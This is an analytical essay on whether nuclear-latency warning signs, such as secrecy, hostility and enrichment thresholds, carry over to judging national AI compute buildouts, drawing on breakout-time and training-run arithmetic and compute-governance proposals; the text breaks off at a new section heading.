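# Do the Warning Signs of Nuclear Latency Apply to National AI Buildouts?

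## Nuclear latency, AI buildouts and how the comparison is tested

Nuclear latency is the capacity to make nuclear weapons without having made them. Scholars usually measure it by asking whether a country runs a plant that enriches uranium or reprocesses spent reactor fuel to extract plutonium. About thirty countries have run such a plant since 1939, and ten of them went on to build nuclear weapons. The same plants can supply power stations or warheads, so rival governments have had to judge what each new one is for. Those governments, and the political scientists who study them, have come to watch for these threat indicators: a hostile owner, a hidden site, threatening talk, the lack of a protecting ally, and progress past some technical threshold.

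A country's AI buildout poses a similar problem. The term covers growth in data centres, the specialised chips and electricity they use, and the advanced models they produce, whether the state or private firms own them. Rival governments can see some of this growth but not its purpose, which the owners may well not have decided either. Whether the nuclear warning signs would help these governments is an open question, and the answer could well differ from sign to sign.

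### One plant, two uses

Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to the 3 to 5 per cent that most power reactors need, or to the 90 or so that a weapon needs. The same centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders, can produce both, though weapons material takes more rounds of separation. Plutonium recovered from spent fuel can likewise be used in fresh fuel or in a bomb.

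Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, divides bomb-making into three tasks: obtaining the fissile material, turning it into a weapon, and fitting the weapon to a missile or aircraft. He considers the first by far the hardest. A country with a working enrichment plant has therefore overcome most of the difficulty, whatever it wanted the plant for. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Scott Sagan frames latency as a question of how quickly a government could develop a weapon if it chose to. Engineers can estimate how long that would take, but outsiders have to infer whether the government intends to do it.

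*Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) contrasts Japan, whose very advanced programme currently has purely civilian aims, with Iran, which kept its enrichment plants and had recently held weapons ambitions, and Taiwan, which went back and forth between energy and weapons. A rival cannot tell which of these cases a new plant will resemble, and the owner's stated purpose does not settle much. Whitlark and Mehta's statistical analysis found that alliances, enduring rivalries and economic capacity drove countries towards latency, while energy needs generally did not. Of the 32 latent states they count, only five never had a weapons programme.

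That tally makes suspicion seem sensible. However, in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* (2019), Ariel Levite, a former senior official of the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission, argues that intelligence estimates, and much of the scholarship built on them, saw a determination to get the bomb in activity that had little or none behind it. He argues that analysts seldom considered other explanations. Both findings can be true, because many latent states did run something that could fairly be called a weapons programme, but many of those programmes were half-hearted, exploratory or meant for bargaining.

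Mistakes of this kind contribute to the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe, they respond, and all may end up worse off although none of them wanted a fight. Dual-use technology makes the dilemma worse because a state with peaceful intentions has little evidence to prove them. Whitlark and Mehta point out that in tense regions even governments that are not considering a weapon may struggle to prove it, and that the spread of latency could set off arms races there.

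In AI, the closest equivalent to enrichment capacity is compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run models. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and its size is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. Running the finished model for users is called inference and uses the same kind of chips. Compute is ambiguous in the same way as enrichment capacity, because a data centre that trains a model for drug research could also train one to find weak points in a foreign power grid, and a single general model might do both.

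Nuclear latency stops short of a definite endpoint, a bomb that a country either has or lacks, but an AI buildout has no agreed endpoint, and its owner uses the products at every stage. Anyone who asks whether a rival's buildout is "hostile" therefore has to say what they fear. The most workable answer is probably that the rival intends to use advanced AI to attack, coerce or lastingly dominate other states. That hypothesis is vaguer than "they are building a bomb", and the evidence for it will be vaguer too.

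### Five signs beyond bare capacity

The capacity to make fissile material is not enough on its own to alarm people. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan all have it, yet Fuhrmann observes in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026) that few if any foreign observers think they have bomb projects under way. Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, notes in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* (2024) that hardly anyone worries about Germany's part in URENCO, a multinational enrichment company, while many governments worry about Iran's enrichment. He gives one reason to do with technology, Iran's closeness to a weapon, and one to do with conduct, its record of destabilising the Middle East.

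Enmity is one sign. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Prime Minister Menachem Begin justified the raid partly by the character of Saddam Hussein, who would have controlled the bombs. Secrecy is another sign. Iran built an enrichment plant near Qom without announcing it, and the United States knew of the site for three years before exposing it in September 2009. Rhetoric is a third sign, but it can be hard to interpret. Gamal Abdel Nasser declared in 1961 that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. Fuhrmann's chapter treats this statement as an attempt to keep Israel from arming, with an implied promise that Egypt would hold back too.

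Alliance ties restrain states from seeking a bomb, and other states are more alarmed when those ties are missing. When South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s, the American ambassador in Seoul urged Washington to make clear that the whole security relationship was at stake. A state without a patron doesn't face this kind of pressure. On technical thresholds, Fuhrmann compares Argentina with Belgium in the early 1980s. If both had tried to build a bomb as fast as they could, they would have finished at about the same time, and Belgium might have finished first. But Argentina was actively working on fissile material and Belgium no longer was, and only Argentina's programme made other states think about proliferation. They reacted to current work on the sensitive step rather than to general industrial ability.

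These examples suggest a pattern but do not prove it. Most of the programmes that caused alarm showed several signs at once, and Iran's showed nearly all of them, so it is hard to say how much each sign contributed.

### What the statistics on latent states measure

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, went beyond anecdotes by compiling a dataset of 241 enrichment and reprocessing facilities in 31 countries from 1939 to 2012. They used it to test whether latent states face more military challenges. They examined pairs of countries year by year from 1945 to 2000, treating one country as the possible challenger and the other as the possible target. A target counted as latent if it had at least one such plant in operation and no bomb. The outcome was a militarized dispute, meaning the challenger threatened, displayed or used force.

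The probability of a dispute was nearly 40 per cent lower when the target had nuclear latency, with other variables held at their averages. The result held when Fuhrmann and Tkach accounted separately for active weapons programmes. They suggest that attackers hold back because a long war might give the target time to assemble a bomb, or because an attack might persuade it that it needs one. They also call the findings far from definitive and leave open whether latency causes the reduction.

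Others have not reproduced this result. Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, used a different design and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Latent states in their data were no safer from military disputes, and the United States was more likely to impose sanctions on them.

In 2023 political scientists tested whether the effect of latency depends on a country's leader. They scored leaders from dovish to hawkish, based on personal background, psychology and political leanings, and tracked countries' disputes up to 2004. Among states without latency, hawks started more disputes than doves. Among latent states that gap disappeared, and latency was associated with starting more disputes under both kinds of leader. Neither the leader's type nor latency made a detectable difference to whether a state was attacked. These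 results give rivals little support for predicting a latent state's behavior from its leader's temperament, although the estimates for latent states are imprecise and there could still be a real gap between hawks and doves.

Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States struck Iran's enrichment plants. Fuhrmann's chapter lists eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered a preventive attack on an adversary's nuclear facilities, meaning one intended to stop a future advantage rather than an imminent attack. These cases are consistent with a lower average rate of disputes, because an average over thousands of pairs of countries can fall while a few pairs become much more dangerous. The 1981 and 2007 targets were also reactors, not the enrichment or reprocessing plants that define latency, and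 Fuhrmann notes that attackers have tended to strike before a site is running and could spread radiation if bombed.

All these studies measure what governments did (disputes, sanctions and strikes), not what they believed. This is a more basic problem for anyone interested in warning signs, because a government may do nothing precisely because it is badly frightened. Ford thinks Iran's nearness to a weapon helped deter President Biden, who opposed an Israeli strike on its nuclear sites. That episode would look peaceful in a dataset of disputes. If Fuhrmann and Tkach are right about the mechanism, alarm caused the 40 per cent drop, so a rival's peaceful behaviour does not prove that it saw nothing to fear.

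### What a sign is worth

A sign is useful to the extent that it turns up more often in dangerous programmes than in harmless ones. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number: the probability of seeing the sign if the rival has hostile aims, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival has none. An observer starts with some odds that the rival is hostile, sees the sign, and revises:

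posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Intelligence services have long known about Bayes' theorem. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, a paper the CIA has since declassified, Jack Zlotnick wrote that the profession is interested in probability because analysts nearly always work from incomplete evidence. Another declassified CIA article describes experiments in which college students watched poker chips drawn one at a time and gave their odds after each draw, so that researchers could compare those odds with the ones calculated using the theorem.

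The nuclear record supplies rough numbers for it. Of Fuhrmann and Tkach's 31 latent countries, 22 built plants at least partly for military purposes and nine did not, so the prior odds of a military purpose are 22 to 9. If a sign is three times as common in military programmes as in civilian ones, seeing it raises the odds to 66 to 9, or about 7 to 1. A sign equally common in both has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds at 22 to 9, even if it looks sinister. Latency itself has a ratio of 1 here, because all 31 countries have it.

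The choice of hypothesis matters as much as the choice of sign. Only ten of the 31 countries acquired weapons, so the prior odds that a country will build the bomb are 10 to 21. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 3 for that hypothesis raises the odds to 30 to 21, which is still not far from even. Levite's complaint about alarmist estimates fits this arithmetic, because an analyst who reports good evidence of some military interest as evidence of a decision to arm has confused two hypotheses.

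Secrecy shows what a strong ratio might look like. Twenty-one of the 31 countries built at least one plant covertly, and Fuhrmann and Tkach judge that all 21 arguably had dedicated weapons programmes. If that is right, covert plants were common among countries seeking a bomb and almost unknown among the rest. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests, because the coding relies on hindsight, and historians who learn that a plant was secret may be more likely to call it military.

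Applying the formula to AI requires caution for two reasons. First, there is no set of 31 finished cases to supply prior odds, so each government uses its own, and governments with very different prior odds can look at the same data centre and still disagree widely. Second, multiplying several ratios is valid only if the signs are independent of one another. Enemies tend to hide things from each other and talk harshly about each other, so treating enmity, secrecy and rhetoric as separate signs often counts the same evidence three times.

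With that in hand, four questions decide whether a nuclear indicator is any use to a government watching an AI buildout:

1. Does it have a counterpart in AI at all? Some signs, such as hostile speeches, exist in any field. Others depend on the physics of uranium.
2. Can a rival observe the counterpart? A sign that only the owner can see gives a rival nothing to work with.
3. Does it separate hostile from harmless programmes? This is the likelihood ratio again, and in AI the denominator needs most care, because ordinary companies may do the suspicious-looking thing every day for commercial reasons.
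4. Has it moved any government to act, for instance to restrict exports, impose sanctions or issue a threat?

The last two questions can have different answers, because governments sometimes act on poor evidence or ignore good evidence. A record of action therefore shows that a sign alarms people, but not whether the alarm is justified.

### Learning from a comparison that breaks down

The answer to some of these questions will be no, and critics of the nuclear analogy would take that as a reason to drop it. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, has made the fullest case against dropping it. She searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history, strategy or institutions, then added works from the reference lists. She excluded works that mention the analogy without engaging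 with a nuclear case or theory, that make no recommendations, or that only propose extending existing treaties to AI weapons. The remaining forty-three works fall into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

The critics she cites list many differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI has uses across the whole economy. AI is digital and hard to detect, and private firms lead its development, whereas states led the development of the bomb. Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and no event like Hiroshima has settled the question. AI also changes quickly, in ways that are hard to forecast. Even the closest parallel, between compute and uranium, has known limits. Chips give off no radiation for a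 detector to pick up, and a developer can release a trained model's parameters for anyone to copy, which has no direct nuclear equivalent.

Hatz accepts most of this but still finds the analogy useful. She argues that authors use the nuclear case for purposes that do not require a close match. It gives them a developed vocabulary for deterrence and stability, which they can also use to state exactly where AI differs. The radical schemes of the 1940s for international control of atomic energy make bold proposals for AI easier to discuss. Authors can also learn from nuclear failures. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The lesson for AI is that rivals will not accept rules that freeze one country's lead. Hatz also counts it as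 a finding when a nuclear policy that succeeded would not work for AI.

Her sample leans somewhat in her favour. Her criteria excluded scholars who studied the nuclear record and drew no advice for AI from it, so it is unsurprising that the 43 works present the exercise as worthwhile. But her point about failure does not depend on the sample, and it applies fairly strongly to threat indicators, which are not the main subject of any of her four areas. Governments that spent decades watching Iraq, Iran and North Korea have habits of suspicion, and their officials may apply them to AI whether or not anyone has checked that they fit. If hiding a large training run turns out to be normal business practice, an official who learned from Qom to treat a hidden facility as near-proof of bad intent will be wrong most of the time.

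## Enrichment thresholds and computing power

Progress in enrichment is the only nuclear warning sign that an outsider can quantify. Physics largely determines how much uranium-235 a bomb needs and how much effort it takes to concentrate it. An observer who knows how much uranium a country holds, how enriched it is, and how many centrifuges the country runs can calculate its breakout time, which is how long it would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb after deciding to do so. A very similar calculation is possible for compute, and the arithmetic is easier. But nobody knows how much computing makes a model dangerous, and the calculation depends on that figure.

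### How enrichment work adds up

Analysts measure the effort in separative work units, or SWU. A plant takes in F kilograms of uranium (the feed) and splits it into P kilograms of richer product and T kilograms of poorer leftovers (the tails). If xf, xp and xt stand for the share of uranium-235 in each, the work required is

SWU = P·V(xp) + T·V(xt) − F·V(xf), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x/(1 − x))

The function V is zero for an even mixture of uranium-235 and uranium-238 and grows as the mixture gets purer in either direction. The formula adds the values of the two streams that leave the plant and subtracts the value of the stream that enters it. The three quantities depend on one another because the amount of uranium leaving the plant must equal the amount entering it, as must the amount of uranium-235.

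The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. At 90 per cent enrichment, that means 27.8 kg of product. A plant that starts from natural uranium (0.711 per cent uranium-235) and leaves tails of 0.3 per cent needs about six tonnes of feed, and the formula gives

27.8 × 1.758 + 6,035 × 5.771 − 6,062 × 4.869 ≈ 5,400 SWU

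If the plant starts with uranium enriched to 60 per cent and accepts tails of 20 per cent, it needs 49 kg of feed and only about 60 SWU. The table adds two starting points in between and shows how long each route would take a hypothetical plant with a capacity of 1,000 SWU a year.

| Starting enrichment | Tails | Feed needed | Work needed | Time at 1,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 0.3% | 6,060 kg | 5,400 SWU | 5.4 years |
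| 5% | 1% | 620 kg | 1,070 SWU | 13 months |
| 20% | 5% | 160 kg | 260 SWU | 3 months |
| 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 60 SWU | 3 weeks |

The work falls so steeply because nearly all of it goes into removing uranium-238. The centrifuges have to process tonnes of it at the start, but little is left by 60 per cent enrichment. Making those 49 kg of 60 per cent material from natural uranium takes about 6,100 SWU, so a country that holds that material has already done 99 per cent of the work.

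The level of enrichment is also fairly good evidence of purpose. Power reactors run on low-enriched fuel. Some research and naval reactors use highly enriched fuel, so a stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent does not prove that its owner wants a bomb, but a country without such reactors has few peaceful reasons to produce it. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1 for low-enriched uranium and much higher for uranium at 60 per cent.

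Iran had such a stock in mid-June 2025, when the Israeli strikes began. The IAEA estimated it at about 440 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, enough feed for nine bombs at 49 kg each. Enriching all of it to 90 per cent would have taken about 560 SWU. The imaginary plant could have done that in less than seven months, producing enough for the first bomb in three weeks.

But breakout time covers only the fissile material. Sagan reviews several engineering studies that estimated how long it takes to build a bomb, and their estimates vary widely. Albert Wohlstetter's team estimated in 1977 that an advanced country with fissile material in hand could finish a bomb within a year. A 2006 study by Robert Harney and colleagues broke the project into 196 tasks and concluded that a state with a prototype enrichment plant would still need 216 weeks. Sagan thinks 216 weeks could be much too long,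 because it assumes American-style testing, which a government in a hurry might skip.

Even the enrichment calculation is imprecise in practice, because operators lose time rearranging centrifuges and a skilled designer can make a bomb with less than 25 kg. These complications change the answer by weeks or by a factor of a few, but they do not make the requirement shrink every year. A better centrifuge does more SWU in a day, but enriching natural uranium to 90 per cent takes the same number of SWU as it did in 1945.

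### When broad measures picked the wrong countries

Sagan reviewed the best-known political science measures of nuclear latency and found that they mostly counted general industry rather than fissile material, a mistake relevant to anyone choosing a measure for AI. Stephen Meyer's 1984 study scored countries on indicators such as steel, nitric acid and electricity production. Meyer had no direct data on nuclear engineers or explosives specialists, so he assumed a country had the engineers if it had run a research reactor for three years, and the explosives specialists if it made cars, or assembled them and also made radios and televisions. By this method, 34 states could have built a bomb in 1982. Richard Stoll later extended the data, assumed that any country could buy uranium on the open market, and counted 48 for 1992.

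North Korea was not one of Stoll's 48 countries because it had too little nitric acid and too few car factories. Yet the IAEA found that it had removed fuel containing plutonium from its Yongbyon reactor in 1989, 1990 and 1991. In 2007 Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke published an improved version of the measure, which still gave North Korea a lower score for 2001 than Trinidad and Tobago. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa also fell short of full capability on their measure, even though it had built six bombs in the 1980s and still had at least 450 kg of highly enriched uranium.

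Sagan argues that these studies confused self-sufficiency, or whether a country could eventually build a bomb with no outside help, with latency, or how quickly it could build one. Steel and chemical engineers have some bearing on self-sufficiency, but that matters less than it seems to, because no nuclear state has ever been fully self-sufficient. The confusion also affected policy debate, because scholars who believed that dozens of countries could already build a bomb concluded that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had failed.

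Capital spending, electricity supply and the number of data centres are AI equivalents of steel production. They are easy to find and describe a country's ability to support a large AI industry over time. They are less useful for judging what a particular developer could train next month, which requires knowing how many chips the developer can use for one job.

### The same sum for a training run

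The compute counterpart of breakout time is

time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, which is below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose a training run needs 10^26 FLOP and the developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40 per cent utilisation. Together they do 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

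Outsiders can estimate most of the values in this formula for a real site. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia, for Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry. They bought satellite images and identified the cooling units on and around the buildings. From the type, size and number of these units, they could estimate roughly how much heat the site can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can use. They excluded one zone of the campus because it had too few cooling towers for AI chips, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were in the remaining buildings.

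They estimate that the chips in operation are equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. If Huawei used the whole site for a single run of 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, it would take about 36 days, or 20 to 80 days across the interval. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times the capacity and could finish the same run in two and a half days.

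An uncertainty of a factor of four is reasonable for a calculation that starts from rooftop cooling equipment. But unlike 25 kg of uranium-235, which is enough material for a bomb, 10^26 FLOP is a round number that doesn't mark any known boundary between a safe model and a weapon.

### The thresholds that lawmakers chose

Lawmakers have set compute thresholds at round numbers anyway. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that a rule now in force under the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's 2025 frontier AI law used the same threshold as the order.

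These thresholds are reasonable for picking out models that deserve a closer look, but they are less useful as a warning sign because the leading companies have already passed them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the largest training runs had probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP and that the compute used in them was growing about fivefold a year. A rival that crosses a threshold today has caught up with ordinary commercial practice. By contrast, Iran's move to 60 per cent enrichment alarmed people partly because almost no country without nuclear weapons had enriched uranium to that level.

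Advocates of an AI treaty also disagree about where to set a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four specify thresholds, and the size at which they would prohibit a training run outright ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand. Negotiators over uranium can disagree about what level of enrichment to allow a country, but their estimates of how much uranium a bomb requires do not differ by anything like that factor.

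Two of the proposals also limit processing speed, which is closer to limiting a country's centrifuges than its uranium. Both would ban runs above 10^27 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* lists one under Miotti, which would cap speed at 10^19 FLOP per second, and the other under Aguirre, which would cap it at 10^20. A system running at the cap would take about three years to reach the banned total under the first proposal and about four months under the second. These are effectively breakout times, so a compute agreement could provide warning time as limits on centrifuges do, if the parties could agree on the total.

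### How much compute each country has

The evidence on national totals is better, and it shows the United States far ahead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei, China's main chip developer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if China cannot get foreign memory chips. These totals go out of date quickly, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, as You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

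Spending, a cruder measure, shows a similar gap. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plan would link the country's scattered sites into a single grid by 2028. State telecoms companies would run most of it, and local suppliers would provide at least 80 per cent of the core technology.

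China's 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) AI buildout plan had been public for almost a year and a half when it made news, though a foreign official might well read it as a sudden mobilisation. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that Chinese officials gave the same figure at a press conference in January 2025. The plan is also much smaller than the American buildout, at only about $60 billion a year against the $760 billion that the largest American data-centre owners are set to invest in 2026. This comparison may understate China's effort, since it is unclear whether the 2 trillion yuan includes what private firms would spend anyway, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba alone plans to invest over $53 billion in three years.

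China's total computing power is harder to establish than America's. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese compute data as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China publishes little about its infrastructure. Smuggling adds uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country. Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude computing power that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, which American export rules generally permit.

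An inspector who could not account for a third of a country's enriched uranium could not give a useful estimate of its breakout time. Failing to account for a third of a country's AI computing power matters less, because an extra third does not change who is ahead. But it could matter a good deal to an agreement that depended on each side staying under an exact limit.

### Two years of algorithmic progress

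Developers also need less and less compute to reach the same ability, because they find better training methods and data. Estimates of the rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put the improvement at 2 to 6 times a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times. The top of that range matches MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which averages the trends at different levels of ability using weights its author chose by judgement. In October 2026, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still found that the sources disagreed by an order of magnitude.

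Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys this literature and offers a best guess of a factor of about ten a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. It calls the evidence shoddy and presents the figure as a personal judgement, but the estimate is one of the most recent central ones and allows for the later stages of training that others leave out. The table shows how this rate would change the computing power needed, over two years, for an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The last column gives the number of chips, of the kind in the example above, that could reach that ability in the same 29 days.

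| Fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after two years | Chips for a 29-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times a year | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25,000 |
| 10 times a year | 10^24 | 1,000 |
| 50 times a year | 4 × 10^22 | 40 |

On the middle estimate, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP now would need only a tenth of the EU's threshold in two years. On the high estimate, a small company could train it. An observer watching only for runs of 10^26 FLOP would miss the run in either case. *The Closing Window* concludes that regulators would have to keep lowering their thresholds, and that the relevant runs would eventually fit on clusters too small to monitor. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the European Commission can update the EU's threshold without the full approval of Parliament, but nobody has settled how experts would choose the new one.

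The drift may be slower for a country that is short of chips. Some of the measured gains come from methods that help more as training runs get larger. *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments in which switching from an older neural network design to the transformer, which current language models use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A developer with little compute would benefit less from such improvements. Other gains come from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Distillation lets a developer follow a leader with little compute, but only after someone has trained the large model.

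*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports this distinction between leaders and followers. It finds that more compute accounts for most of the progress at the frontier. Compute there grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period studied, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry contributed a factor of 7.5. Meanwhile, the compute needed to reach more modest levels of ability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. A count of chips is therefore a fairly good guide to who is likely to have the most advanced models, but a poor guide to who lacks a particular dangerous ability, especially one the leaders reached a couple of years ago.

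### Chips that change jobs

A centrifuge plant produces a stock of uranium that inspectors can weigh, but computing power cannot be stockpiled, because a chip left idle one year can't do any more operations the next. Developers do accumulate trained models, and a finished general model is probably the closest thing in AI to a stock of 60 per cent uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, which means further training to adapt a model to a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training. About the same share of the enrichment work remains once uranium reaches 60 per cent.

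The last step may be as short in AI as in enrichment, but the general model that makes it short does not distinguish hostile owners from ordinary ones. Every large AI company has such a model because that is what it sells, whereas Iran had little civilian use for its stock of enriched uranium.

Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer, or by sampling many answers and choosing the best. Ansari points out that none of the existing thresholds covers this use of compute. In one of his illustrations, an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 if the model uses more compute to answer. A country could therefore stay well below a training threshold and reach the same ability by using the chips that serve its users.

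The same chips do both jobs, so a rival who counts them learns how large an effort is possible but not what the owner is doing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. A government might make similar estimates for a foreign company, but the company could change the split much faster than it could build a data centre.

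Tadepalli examines a more extreme possibility, in which AI systems do enough of the research on AI for progress to accelerate with no new chips or researchers. His model depends on how fast AI takes over research tasks and how fast each unit of compute becomes more productive at those tasks. Progress accelerates only if both rates are high enough, and it did so in 49 per cent of his simulations. The true chance may be lower, because the model ignores possible delays from a shortage of compute for training or experiments. But if the model is roughly right, a country's AI could improve dramatically with no change in the buildings and cooling towers visible in satellite images. Uranium enrichment has no equivalent, since improving the plant cannot increase the amount of uranium-235 in a given stock.

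### The case for counting chips

Computing power is still one of the best measures a government has of a foreign AI programme. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to uranium because states that secured uranium could enforce rules and limit the spread of weapons, and chips now carry similar strategic weight. They want governments to know where high-end chips are and to stop smugglers from supplying terrorists and small hostile states. The comparison works best for this kind of tracking, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and large numbers of them need buildings, power and cooling that are hard to disguise. A country with only a few thousand chips is unlikely to be training the world's most advanced model, even if its leaders say it is.

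Compute is also more objective than the alternatives. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls it a pragmatic but indirect proxy for risk, and favours it over tests of a model's abilities as the main threshold because no set of tests can cover every danger. Compute also allows earlier intervention. A rival government usually cannot get hold of a model to test before its owner releases it. It can, however, estimate the size of a data centre that is still under construction.

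These are good arguments for using compute to measure capacity, but compute is much weaker evidence of hostile aims. A government that wanted to dominate its neighbours would buy as many chips as it could, and so would a company with a popular chatbot. The likelihood ratio of a large buildout is therefore probably not far above 1. Spending is not a reliable sign of ambition either. Brookings describes Chinese policymakers and the country's AI industry overall as more interested in efficient models and wide adoption than in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. If that is right, some of the chips in China's new data centres will run factory software and customer service, and a rival who assumed that all of them would be used for training would overestimate the threat.

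Some changes in a buildout would probably be more informative than its size. An owner that moved most of its chips from paying customers to a single unexplained project would be giving up revenue, which an ordinary company rarely does without a reason. That would be a little closer to enriching uranium past the level any reactor needs, but it is still weaker evidence because a company racing to release its next model might do the same for a few months. An outsider who can count the cooling towers would struggle to tell the two apart.

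## Undeclared nuclear sites and undisclosed training runs

A government can calculate breakout time, or the length of a training run, only for sites it knows about. Rivals also treat hiding a nuclear site as evidence of intent, usually with good reason. AI developers keep far more secrets than nuclear operators do, but nearly all of them do it to stay ahead of competitors.

### Why a hidden plant causes alarm

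States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, which measures and inspects it. A government that only wants fuel for power stations loses little by complying, since its plant keeps running and foreign suppliers will still deal with it. If it hides the plant, it gains nothing and risks sanctions and losing those suppliers. A government that wants a bomb has much more to fear from inspectors, so it may well accept those risks.

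Fuhrmann and Tkach's counts allow a rough estimate of how strongly covert construction indicates a military purpose. If all 21 countries that built covertly are among the 22 with military purposes, the data contain no covert civilian programme and the likelihood ratio is infinite, which such a small sample can't justify. A common correction adds half a case to every count. Then 21.5 of 23 military programmes built covertly, against 0.5 of 10 civilian ones, for a ratio of about 19. Evidence of covert construction would raise the odds of a military purpose from 22:9 to about 46:1. The true ratio is probably lower, because hindsight influenced the coding.

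Iran's nuclear program shows why the duty to declare matters and how its terms can be disputed. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant that Iran was building near Natanz. Iran replied that its agreement with the IAEA required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, which was a defensible argument for not having declared the construction. But inspectors then found that Iran had imported uranium in 1991 and tested centrifuges with uranium without telling the agency, which breached the agreement under any reading.

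Iran's duty to report the plant was clearer at Fordow, near Qom. Iran had agreed in 2003 to report new plants as soon as it decided to build them, and the IAEA did not accept Iran's attempt in 2007 to withdraw from that agreement. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to keep a power reactor fueled. Iran said it had built the plant inside a mountain to protect it from air attack, which was a reasonable concern.

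Syria disguised its reactor at al-Kibar with outer walls and a roof that hid its shape. American officials later dated the start of construction to about 2001 and said they became confident of the building's purpose only in 2007, the year Israel bombed it. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Such sites may become easier to hide. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) simulate AI steadily improving the tools for building a bomb while detection improves only in steps, and outsiders become less sure of what they would detect.

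### Secrets with a commercial reason

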